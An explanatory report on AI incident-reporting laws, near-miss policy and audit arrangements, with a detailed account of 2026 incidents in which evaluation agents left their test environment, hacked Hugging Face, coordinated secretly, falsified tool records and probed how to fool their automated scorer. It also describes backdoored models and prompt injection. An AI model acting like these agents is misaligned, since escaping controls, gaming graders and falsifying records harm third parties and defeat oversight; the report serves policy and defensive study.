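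In practice, though, the duty probably doesn't bind anyone yet. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until it applies, a provider can argue that its system isn't high-risk and that it has nothing to report. Another amended provision supports this reading. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act will generally apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It would be strange if a provider had to report incidents in 2026 under a law that mostly won't apply to the same system in 2028. No court has ruled on this, and a cautious provider might report anyway.

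The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, it will usually report to the Commission's AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. A company that builds on someone else's model will normally report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Companies could therefore report incidents caused by the same faulty model to different bodies. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but a Council of the EU document on the Omnibus proposal still listed it as in preparation.

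### When is the theft of a model reportable?

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a leading developer's newest model, and the developer finds out two days later. The intruder hasn't used the model yet, and nobody has been hurt.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so theft alone might not qualify. But under the Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable in its own right, including the theft of model weights and a model copying itself out of the developer's control. A developer that has signed the Code should send its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It should then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and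 a final report within 60 days after that.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
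2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. This means a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

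The theft isn't reportable under the first clause because nobody has been injured. It isn't reportable under the others either, unless the model helped the thief by deceiving its developer. If a criminal later used the stolen model to injure one person, the developer would have to report within 15 days of discovering this, but it might never find out which model the criminal used.

The first clause also covers tampering. An intruder who planted a backdoor in a frontier model before its release would be modifying the weights without authorization. But the developer wouldn't have to report this to California unless someone was hurt, even if the backdoor had already leaked thousands of passwords.

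The EU's Code seems better designed than California's law for thefts, because outside help is most useful in the days after one. But the Code binds only signatories, and a developer can comply with Article 55 in other ways. California's legislature set a high threshold for reporting because it wanted early warning of catastrophes without too much paperwork. A developer that has just lost its most valuable asset will also often call the FBI without being told to.

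Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well SB 53 is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries starting in January 2027, but it must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office has to review only those from developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

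New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline than California's law but won't cover more kinds of incident. An earlier version covered incidents tied to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version uses California's definition. New York should therefore receive reports up to 12 days before California does, but the stolen model might not be reported to either state.

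### Does anyone outside the EU require reports?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only encourages them to report those involving less powerful models. New York will soon have a mandatory reporting duty too.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts all three laws but states that no other jurisdiction mandated AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. That depends on what "AI-specific" means. Since 2022, India's computer emergency response team has required companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI and machine-learning systems, within six hours. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover. Neither country has a separate reporting law for AI, but a company there that ignored these duties because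 they fall outside a strict definition of "AI-specific" would be taking a risk.

Other countries have put less into force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts five reporting provisions in India and three in Israel. Brazil has four, but three are in a bill that has been before its legislature for more than three years. South Korea's only provision is outside its AI legislation. The number of provisions doesn't show how many companies must report, since one broad duty can cover more companies than five narrow ones.

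### Vulnerabilities and cyber incidents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may lead to more reports about AI products than the AI Act does. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply until December 2027, but its reporting duties started on September 11, 2026, and cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, such as an intruder breaking into the company's systems and adding malicious code to an update.

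The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, describing the problem and any steps users can take. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer submits all of these through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA.

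The manufacturer has to report a vulnerability only once a malicious actor has exploited it. The researcher who hijacks an email assistant in her own test account has found a vulnerability, but the manufacturer has no duty to report it yet. If a criminal then uses the same hidden text to steal a customer's email, the manufacturer must report it within 24 hours of learning of the attack. The manufacturer may have trouble recognizing the attack, because a stolen email and an email the user asked the assistant to send can look alike in a log.

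From December 2027, manufacturers must also report a vulnerability in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. This is one of the few legal duties to pass information up the supply chain. It would help volunteers who maintain model-loading libraries, because companies that now quietly patch their own copies would have to tell the maintainers.

China requires suppliers to report much earlier. Since September 2021, hardware and software suppliers have had to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if no one has exploited it. Researchers generally can't publish a vulnerability before a fix is available, and can't give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the supplier. If the researcher with the email attack worked in Shanghai, she could report it to the assistant's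 American supplier, but reporting it to an American coordination center could break the rules.

Governments that collect reports of unpatched vulnerabilities could also use them to attack people. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's rules may have helped Chinese state hackers, and in 2023 dozens of security experts made a similar objection to the draft Cyber Resilience Act. The EU limited its final rule to vulnerabilities that attackers already know about, which considerably reduces the danger. National response teams can also delay passing on sensitive details. China's rules give officials more warning but also more unexploited vulnerabilities.

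China added faster rules for reporting incidents in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively major incident, and most other network operators have four. Such incidents include leaks of more than a million people's personal information. These are general cybersecurity rules, so they apply whether an AI agent or a careless employee caused the leak.

### Who has to report the backdoored customer-service agent?

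Suppose the small company in the running example is in the EU. Its backdoored agent sends customers' names, home addresses and order histories to a stranger, and an employee notices the leak the next morning.

The company has no duty under Article 73 and is unlikely to have one even after the postponed rules start, because a customer-service agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. It probably has none under the Cyber Resilience Act either, since it runs the agent on its own website and doesn't sell it as a product. If it licensed the agent to other shops as software they could install, it would be a manufacturer and would probably have to report attackers' use of the backdoor within 24 hours.

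The base model's developer must report the leak only if the model poses a systemic risk and the leak counts as a serious incident. Most small open-weight models fall well below the threshold for systemic risk. Even with a larger model, the developer could reasonably say that the fine-tuner caused the problem, and may not know that the fine-tuned copy exists.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the leak, because nobody has been physically injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. They probably wouldn't apply to the model in any case.

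The fine-tuner, known only by an account name, has no clear reporting duty if the model was a free hobby project. None of these laws requires the hub to report the backdoor to an AI regulator. The hosting firm may have to report under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, if the attack seriously affected its own service, but here its servers ran exactly as the customer instructed.

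That leaves data protection law, specifically the GDPR. The company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the company must tell them too. The hosting firm, which processes the records on the company's behalf, must tell the company about any breach it discovers. A British company would have much the same duties but would report to the Information Commissioner's Office. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

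Elsewhere, the duty to report depends on whose records leaked and what they contained. California requires companies to notify residents within 30 days, but only for listed types of data, such as Social Security numbers or passwords with usernames. Names, addresses and order histories generally don't qualify, so a California company might not have to notify anyone. In China, a leak affecting a few thousand people would be too small for the four-hour rule, but the separate privacy law would still generally require the company to inform the authorities promptly.

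In its GDPR notification, the company tells the authority what kind of data leaked, roughly how many people were affected, what might happen to them and what it is doing about the breach. It doesn't have to identify the model, and it has no general duty to warn the hub or the other companies that downloaded the same file. The authority could therefore read an accurate report without learning that the same backdoor was running in 39 other companies. It might find out if it asked about the cause, but many small breaches don't lead to an investigation.

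### What the incident databases count

Public databases fill some of the gaps in these laws. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and encourages them with a leaderboard. The OECD's monitor collects reports from news outlets and covers hazards, meaning potential dangers, as well as incidents. The AIAAIC repository includes publicly known events that might cause harm. All three are voluntary, and none has access to the confidential reports that companies send to regulators.

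These collections are useful for finding examples. A hospital buying an AI system can look up how similar systems have failed, and a journalist can check whether a company's "unprecedented" accident has happened before. They are much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × rate of harm × share of cases that get recorded

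Suppose companies run 100,000 customer-service agents and one in 1,000 leaks data in a year, which makes 100 leaks. If the press covers a tenth of them, a database records ten. The next year, companies run 200,000 agents with the same leak rate, and journalists, now more interested, cover 30% of the leaks. The database records 60 incidents, six times as many, although each agent is as safe as before.

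Their case study shows how large the distortion can be. They looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among American users who had asked for support. They found eight matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matches rose from two to 12, but the estimated number of affected conversations rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because of two broad entries.

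They then tried to estimate the real numbers from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. Conversations in which Americans sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm increased, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. Allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm had fallen.

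Security incidents are even harder to count. Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks and concluded that the available data couldn't support a trend, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failures go unreported. News-based databases also favor sudden, dramatic events covered in English, so they might contain several entries about a chatbot that swore at a customer and none about a backdoor that quietly copies one record a day.

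A low count therefore isn't good evidence that attacks are rare, but there are other reasons to think sophisticated attacks on models haven't been common so far. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that criminals usually prefer phishing, stolen passwords and ordinary supply-chain attacks, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks tailored to a particular model. This could change as agents gain access to more valuable data.

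### Should companies report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when the backdoor's trigger arrives while the customer database is offline. A report then would be more useful than one after the leak, because other companies could remove the model before losing anything.

Dixon and Frase of CSET, the Georgetown research center, propose mandatory reporting of all incidents, including near misses. The usual model is aviation, where European airlines and pilots must report many events in which nobody was hurt, and investigators use the reports to find dangerous patterns. The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange would do something similar for AI, but only among companies that choose to join.

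Sidhu and colleagues warn that a broader reporting duty would create more work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. An email assistant might block 10,000 messages containing hidden instructions a day. If each counted as a reportable near miss, that one product would generate 3.65 million reports a year, and officials would probably miss the few that mattered.

A narrower definition could solve much of this by requiring companies to report only cases in which their safeguards failed and luck prevented harm. It would exclude the blocked emails, because the filter worked, but include the agent that tried to send records to a stranger, because only the database outage stopped it. Companies would still have to decide what was luck, and some would wrongly credit their safeguards, but a regulator could publish examples to make this harder. A small company could send a short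 first report and add technical details only if the authority asked.

### Would a common form help?

Companies currently face different questions depending on who wants the report. Sidhu and colleagues compared three approaches. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems asks for the product's serial number and software version, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria and asks early on whether people misused the system or relied on it too much. CSET would also request documents such as model cards and ask how easily someone could repair the harm.

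Even simple parts of the Commission's form can be hard to fill in, such as an incident's "end date", which the form doesn't define. It could be the day the company switched off the agent or the day it recovered the stolen records, but the company may never recover them.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a common template for initial, follow-up and final reports, which share a reference number. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which is a sensible way to get them to report early without forcing them to guess. They can also list several systems that may have contributed to the same incident.

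The form would still need additions for supply-chain incidents. It has fields for a model's name, version and type, but no separate fields for where the company downloaded the model, which base model it came from or the file's hash. The small company could fill in every required field correctly, and investigators still couldn't tell which copy had the backdoor. Three optional fields would fix this with little extra work, at least for companies that had kept records.

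A common form could let a company write one account of an incident and send it to several authorities. The legal triggers for reporting would still differ, so someone would have to check whether each authority was entitled to the account and when it was due. A common form could also spread mistakes, because if it left out an important question, every country using it would lack the answer.

### What should a report about an agent contain?

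A report on a simple chatbot can often show the user's question and the model's answer. An agent may take 50 steps before anything goes wrong, and the step that caused the damage may look harmless by itself. Two lead researchers, Pustozerova and Grosse, gathered input from 23 experts in universities and industry on what a report should record when someone compromises an agent. Their proposals include:

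- the messages, reasoning and outside data that led to the incident, with the source and version of the data;
- what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it;
- the tools it could use, and the tools it did use;
- how much freedom its designers intended it to have, and how much it had in practice;
- whose identity and permissions it used for each action;
- which other agents it communicated with, and through which protocols.

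In the running example, these records would show the agent reading a message with the trigger, opening the customer database and calling its email tool with a stranger's address. They would also show that the agent had permission to read every customer's record. An investigator could then distinguish the backdoor from an ordinary software bug, though finding out who planted it would take more work.

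The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, which providers and the companies using the systems must generally retain for at least six months. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool use, memory or delegated tasks. Six months may also be too short. If an attacker adds a few false entries to an agent's memory every week, the company might notice only after it has deleted the earliest evidence.

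The main objection is that a detailed report could cause a second leak. The full record of a customer-service agent contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. It may also contain passwords the agent used to access other systems, or confidential instructions that would interest a competitor. The experts say an attacker could cause an incident because the law would then force the victim to disclose information. An attacker might also send false reports and compare them with published totals to work out details of a competitor's incident.

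Their best answer is for the company to keep the full record in a form that makes tampering visible, send the authority a summary, and hand over more only for an investigation or a court case. Public reports could use broad categories instead of written descriptions, since a description may identify a company even without naming it. That would protect confidentiality but make it harder for outsiders to learn from the reports. For example, the category "model compromised through third-party component" could cover the backdoored model, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether they had a copy.

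The list of fields is preliminary. The experts didn't test whether companies could collect all this information at a reasonable cost, or whether it would help investigators solve more cases. A compromised agent might alter its own logs, so a company would need to store them somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

### Playbooks and the fear of liability

A playbook sets out in advance who does what during an incident. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security, and better systems for sharing incident information sixth. Playbooks didn't reach the top ten for importance, so the specialists apparently considered them inexpensive but limited in effect.

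The agenda calls for playbooks tailored to AI supply chains, which ordinary response plans often don't cover well. Under its existing plan, the small company might change its passwords and restore its servers from a backup, which would put the backdoored model back online. Under a better plan, it would keep a copy of the model file as evidence, switch to a model from another source, notify the data protection authority and report the original file to the hub. The plan could also include deadlines and contact details, so that nobody had to look them up during the first 72 hours.

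Companies may still hesitate to write everything down. A frank report that "we gave the agent access to every customer's record because it was easier" would help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it would be even more useful to a customer suing the company. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report as little and as late as the law allows.

Legislators can reduce this fear without excusing negligence. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, making a required report doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. German law generally prevents authorities from using a GDPR breach notification to fine the company that sent it, unless the company agrees. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend looking at European aviation, which combines mandatory reports with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture" of not punishing people for honest mistakes.

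Aviation's approach to incident reporting may be hard to copy for AI. An airline usually knows which aircraft, crew and airport were involved, and its regulator already supervises all of them. An AI incident may involve another company's model, and protecting the reporting company from punishment doesn't protect it from the supplier's legal claim that the accusation is false. Legal protection for good-faith reports would need to cover such claims too, or companies would have a reason to describe an incident without naming the model.

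## Who noticed the AI security incidents of 2026 first?

In the best-documented case, the victim noticed first. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered a break-in and announced it before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. The Australian government, by contrast, did not learn that an AI agent had accessed its Medicare portal until 84 days afterwards.

The table counts each delay from the start of the incident.

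| Incident | Start | What happened next | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an internal OpenAI server | June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 | 1 |
| Takeover of an internal OpenAI server | June 26 | OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 | 9 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 | 2 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face told the public on July 16 | 5 |
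| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged later activity on OpenAI's own network on July 19 | 8 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely link on July 20 | 9 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI told the public on July 21 | 10 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on August 26 | 46 |
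| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | The Australian government received notice on September 10 | 84 |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | April | Anthropic told the public on July 30 | 91–120 |

The last figure is a range because it depends on which day in April the count starts. The Hugging Face delays would each be two days longer if counted from July 9. Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, but the first two days were mostly preparation elsewhere.

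### Two investigations of one break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, copied four private code repositories and proposed a code change to one of them. Nobody accepted the change, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

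Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a combination of security signals, which its monitoring sorts with a language model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says only that the detection happened "earlier this week". It was probably by Monday, July 13, when the company cut off the agents. The attack had started on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests the weekend may have slowed the company down.

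Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had tampered with its public models or datasets, which was the most important concern for a hub that other companies download from. It also checked its own software packages. It later said that the intruders had read five customer datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

But Hugging Face couldn't tell who had attacked it. From a log of more than 17,000 events, it could reconstruct what the agents did, but it didn't know which model they used. In its disclosure, it suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. The attack came mainly from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running itself, with help from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and both had reduced safeguards.

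Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. It wasn't clear then whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

OpenAI, by contrast, held the records of what its agents had done, but nobody there had connected them with Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI, but the technical report came out later and is probably the better source.

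OpenAI eventually learned what had happened through an alert about a different episode. On July 19, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the company's research network, where agents were expanding their access. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its systems were broken into. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had just identified, which showed that the two companies had been investigating the same agents.

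OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Almost all of the nine-day delay in notifying the victim came from OpenAI failing to notice, so a stricter notification deadline would have made little difference. If the agents had left its network alone on July 19, OpenAI might have gone on believing it was only a worried customer.

Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by July 23, but it then found another version, which it shut down on July 29. Accounting for all the copies of a model took nine days, even inside a single company with every reason to hurry. A hub would find it much harder to warn everyone running a faulty download.

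### Three alerts and a wrong decision

OpenAI could have discovered the problem earlier. Its own report describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes.

A team at OpenAI noticed the first incident around May 26. Agents in a training run had started leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and some had reached the internet without permission. On May 26, agents also wrote to a Hugging Face repository under someone else's account, more than six weeks before the July attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two events were connected.

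On June 26, agents took control of the internal server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call responders then advised that there was no need to stop it. This was a bad decision, because the hacking had moved to a target outside the exercise. But it was understandable, since the evaluation was supposed to make agents behave like hackers, and signs of hacking would have looked like signs that the test was working.

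The agents overloaded the server, which failed on July 4. A second alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders found that somebody had gained an administrator's powers and took the server offline that day. Reporting to the supplier worked well. The responders told JFrog, which makes the software, about the serious underlying flaw on July 6, one day after they understood what had happened.

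OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The incident responders hadn't understood that the agents were communicating with one another, so they had repaired the server without dealing with the behavior. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

Sidhu and colleagues, cited at the start, say that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. That figure is hard to apply to these events. It comes from research by Yan and colleagues (2025) on production incidents, meaning failures in services that customers are already using. Those aren't specifically security incidents, and an internal test isn't a production service, so the percentage can't be used to predict who will notice the next break-in. It does support the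 general point that automated monitors miss a lot.

At OpenAI, though, automated monitors sent alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. On June 27, the problem was the decision made after the alert, and the agents stayed in the server for another eight days. A study that counts who reported an incident first would still record that alert as a success for the monitors.

OpenAI has since expanded a system that examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The company says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many of the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and it is easier to design an alarm for a known event than for the next one. An alert on July 10 would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents.

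The company has tried to fix that part too. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rightly requires them to justify continuing, whereas on June 27 the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In the complaint, the state describes a later incident in which an agent left its test environment during a training run on September 20. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI had become much better at noticing incidents but still took about four times as long to act as its new procedure seems to allow. In August, it was still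 working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answered an alert.

### When the delay lasts for months

An AI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 18, and the government received notice 84 days later, on September 10. That interval is harder to interpret than the nine days in the Hugging Face case. Access to a health insurance portal raises an obvious concern about personal information.

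A delay like this combines the time the company took to discover the access with the time it then waited before telling the government. If the company found out on September 8, it reported the access within two days, and the failure was in its monitoring, which a better alarm would fix. If it found out on June 20, it kept quiet for 82 days, which a reporting deadline would address. Most reporting laws set the deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can take months to report one and still comply.

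California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's agents reached Australian government websites, among other places. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behavior. Such a search could find incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. That would be a good reason for old incidents to emerge late in the year, though it wouldn't excuse a long delay in disclosing an incident after finding it.

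On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organizations' systems during evaluations dating back to April. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another to check its records, a benefit of publishing that incident counts don't measure. If that happened here, though, the public learned about the April breaches only because of an unrelated break-in at Hugging Face.

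Meta and Google also had incidents during testing. The public first learned of Google's from a newspaper, and the company confirmed it only afterwards. Newspapers usually need a source who knows about an incident and is willing to talk, so the press is a useful check on a company that keeps quiet about something its staff have noticed, but it's of little use for incidents that nobody has noticed.

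### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, to examine the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

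OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. From this evidence, they established that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI and METR also reached different conclusions about the agents' aims. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to the exercises, and Fortune (2026) gave much the same explanation in July. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If agents are looking only for answers, a developer can reduce the danger by keeping answer keys off other companies' sites, but this won't help much if they are looking for any information about how they will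 be graded.

The visit was originally planned for two days. At that stage the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data. Until the third visit, they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it actually belonged to an agent that was organizing much of the work. If they had stopped after the original two days, they would have published a worse account without knowing it.

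OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR accepted no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly out of concern that other companies might refuse to let investigators in if the report was too damaging, but it stands by its findings.

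The agreed questions concerned what the agents did and why. These subjects were outside the investigation:

- the events in May, and the activity on OpenAI's network after July 13;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended;
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else;
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly, and whether its planned changes would work.

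METR couldn't check OpenAI's account of which alerts the company received, who saw them and why they did nothing. METR didn't see the technical report before publication and had no role in confirming its claims. It also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly either, so it had to ask for any further data.

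The evidence also had problems. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did much of this work. Nothing suggests this distorted the results, but an investigator would normally avoid asking a participant to summarize the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, also contained tool records that the agents had falsified. These seemed to be small experiments, but METR couldn't rule out more sophisticated falsification that its search had missed.

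METR had already explained that in a fuller investigation, investigators would look for the causes in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address them, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR also sees value in a shorter first investigation that gives the public the basic facts sooner. The August report is best read as one of these shorter investigations.

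In its August summary, OpenAI credits the security company CrowdStrike with helping to validate its understanding of the incident. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, a common arrangement after a serious breach that usually leaves the client in control of what the public sees. The California lawsuit may produce a more independent account of the missed warnings, since the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but OpenAI could settle before much of that evidence becomes public.

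### The incidents that aren't in the table

A table of disclosed incidents leaves out those that companies noticed but did not disclose. California's complaint gives some idea of how many there may be, alleging that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and that it had made only 27 of these incidents public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, gives the same figures and adds that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures.

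If those numbers are right, the public knew about at most roughly a third of the incidents. The 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks by OpenAI's agents. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count as a loss of control, and a company could reasonably decide not to announce every such case. But outsiders can't judge whether the other 53 or more were trivial, because OpenAI alone decided not to announce them.

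The table leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which makes the delays before discovery look shorter than they are. If two break-ins happened on July 11, and one took five days to discover and the other 200, a table compiled in December 2026 would include only the first, because the second would not come to light until January 27, 2027. These few cases therefore don't show that companies typically find out within three or four months.

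The cases are also unrepresentative because they mostly involve large developers whose own agents misbehaved during tests, and those developers keep detailed records of what their agents do. OpenAI, for example, could read the reasoning of an agent that had attacked Hugging Face. No such record exists when somebody uploads a malicious model to a hub, and outside security companies have often been the first to notice the upload.

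The backdoored customer-service agent would be even harder to detect. Hugging Face had a security team and an AI system watching for intruders, while the small company might have neither. The leak would also look like ordinary work, because the agent is allowed to open customer records and send emails. The first person to notice might be a customer who got suspicious messages at an address she had given to only one shop.

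## Could independent audits close the gap?

Independent audits could help most inside the largest developers, where outsiders can't see who can change a model's weights or what staff do when a monitoring tool raises an alert. They would help much less with a backdoored model that a stranger uploads to a model hub. As of December 2026, most audit arrangements are promises, or laws whose main duties haven't taken effect. Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028.

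### Four arrangements with one name

People use the word "audit" for at least four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Evidence the auditor sees | Who pays | Who reads the result | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Mostly the model's answers | The developer, a government or a charity | The developer, and sometimes the public in summary | The developer decides |
| Checking compliance with the developer's own policy | Internal documents, records and staff interviews | Usually the developer | The developer; in Illinois, also officials and the public, with redactions | In Illinois, a possible civil penalty |
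| Certifying security controls against an outside standard | Samples of records showing that the controls work | The developer | Mostly customers | The developer fixes the problem or loses the certificate |
| Placing evaluators inside the company | Whatever the agreement allows, over weeks or months | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Nothing automatic |

Testing is the easiest to arrange, because the developer can give an outsider little more than an account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Some developers used outside testers without naming them, so nobody else could ask the testers what they had done. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent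 method and supply expertise the developer lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which gives the developer a lot of discretion.

Governments have tried to improve the quality of this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 the network issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But even a very good test of a model's answers will probably miss a backdoor if the tester doesn't know its trigger.

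An auditor can instead check whether a developer follows its own policy. If the policy says that two people must approve any change to the weights, the auditor can pick ten changes and look for both approvals. The weakness is that the developer writes the policy, so a developer that promised two approvals and sometimes got one would do worse in the audit than a developer that promised nothing.

Certification avoids this because somebody else wrote the standard. The best known is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. But a company can choose which part of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer has to read the scope. A certificate for the customer billing system is not evidence that the computers that train the models are secure. General security standards also weren't written with poisoned training data in mind.

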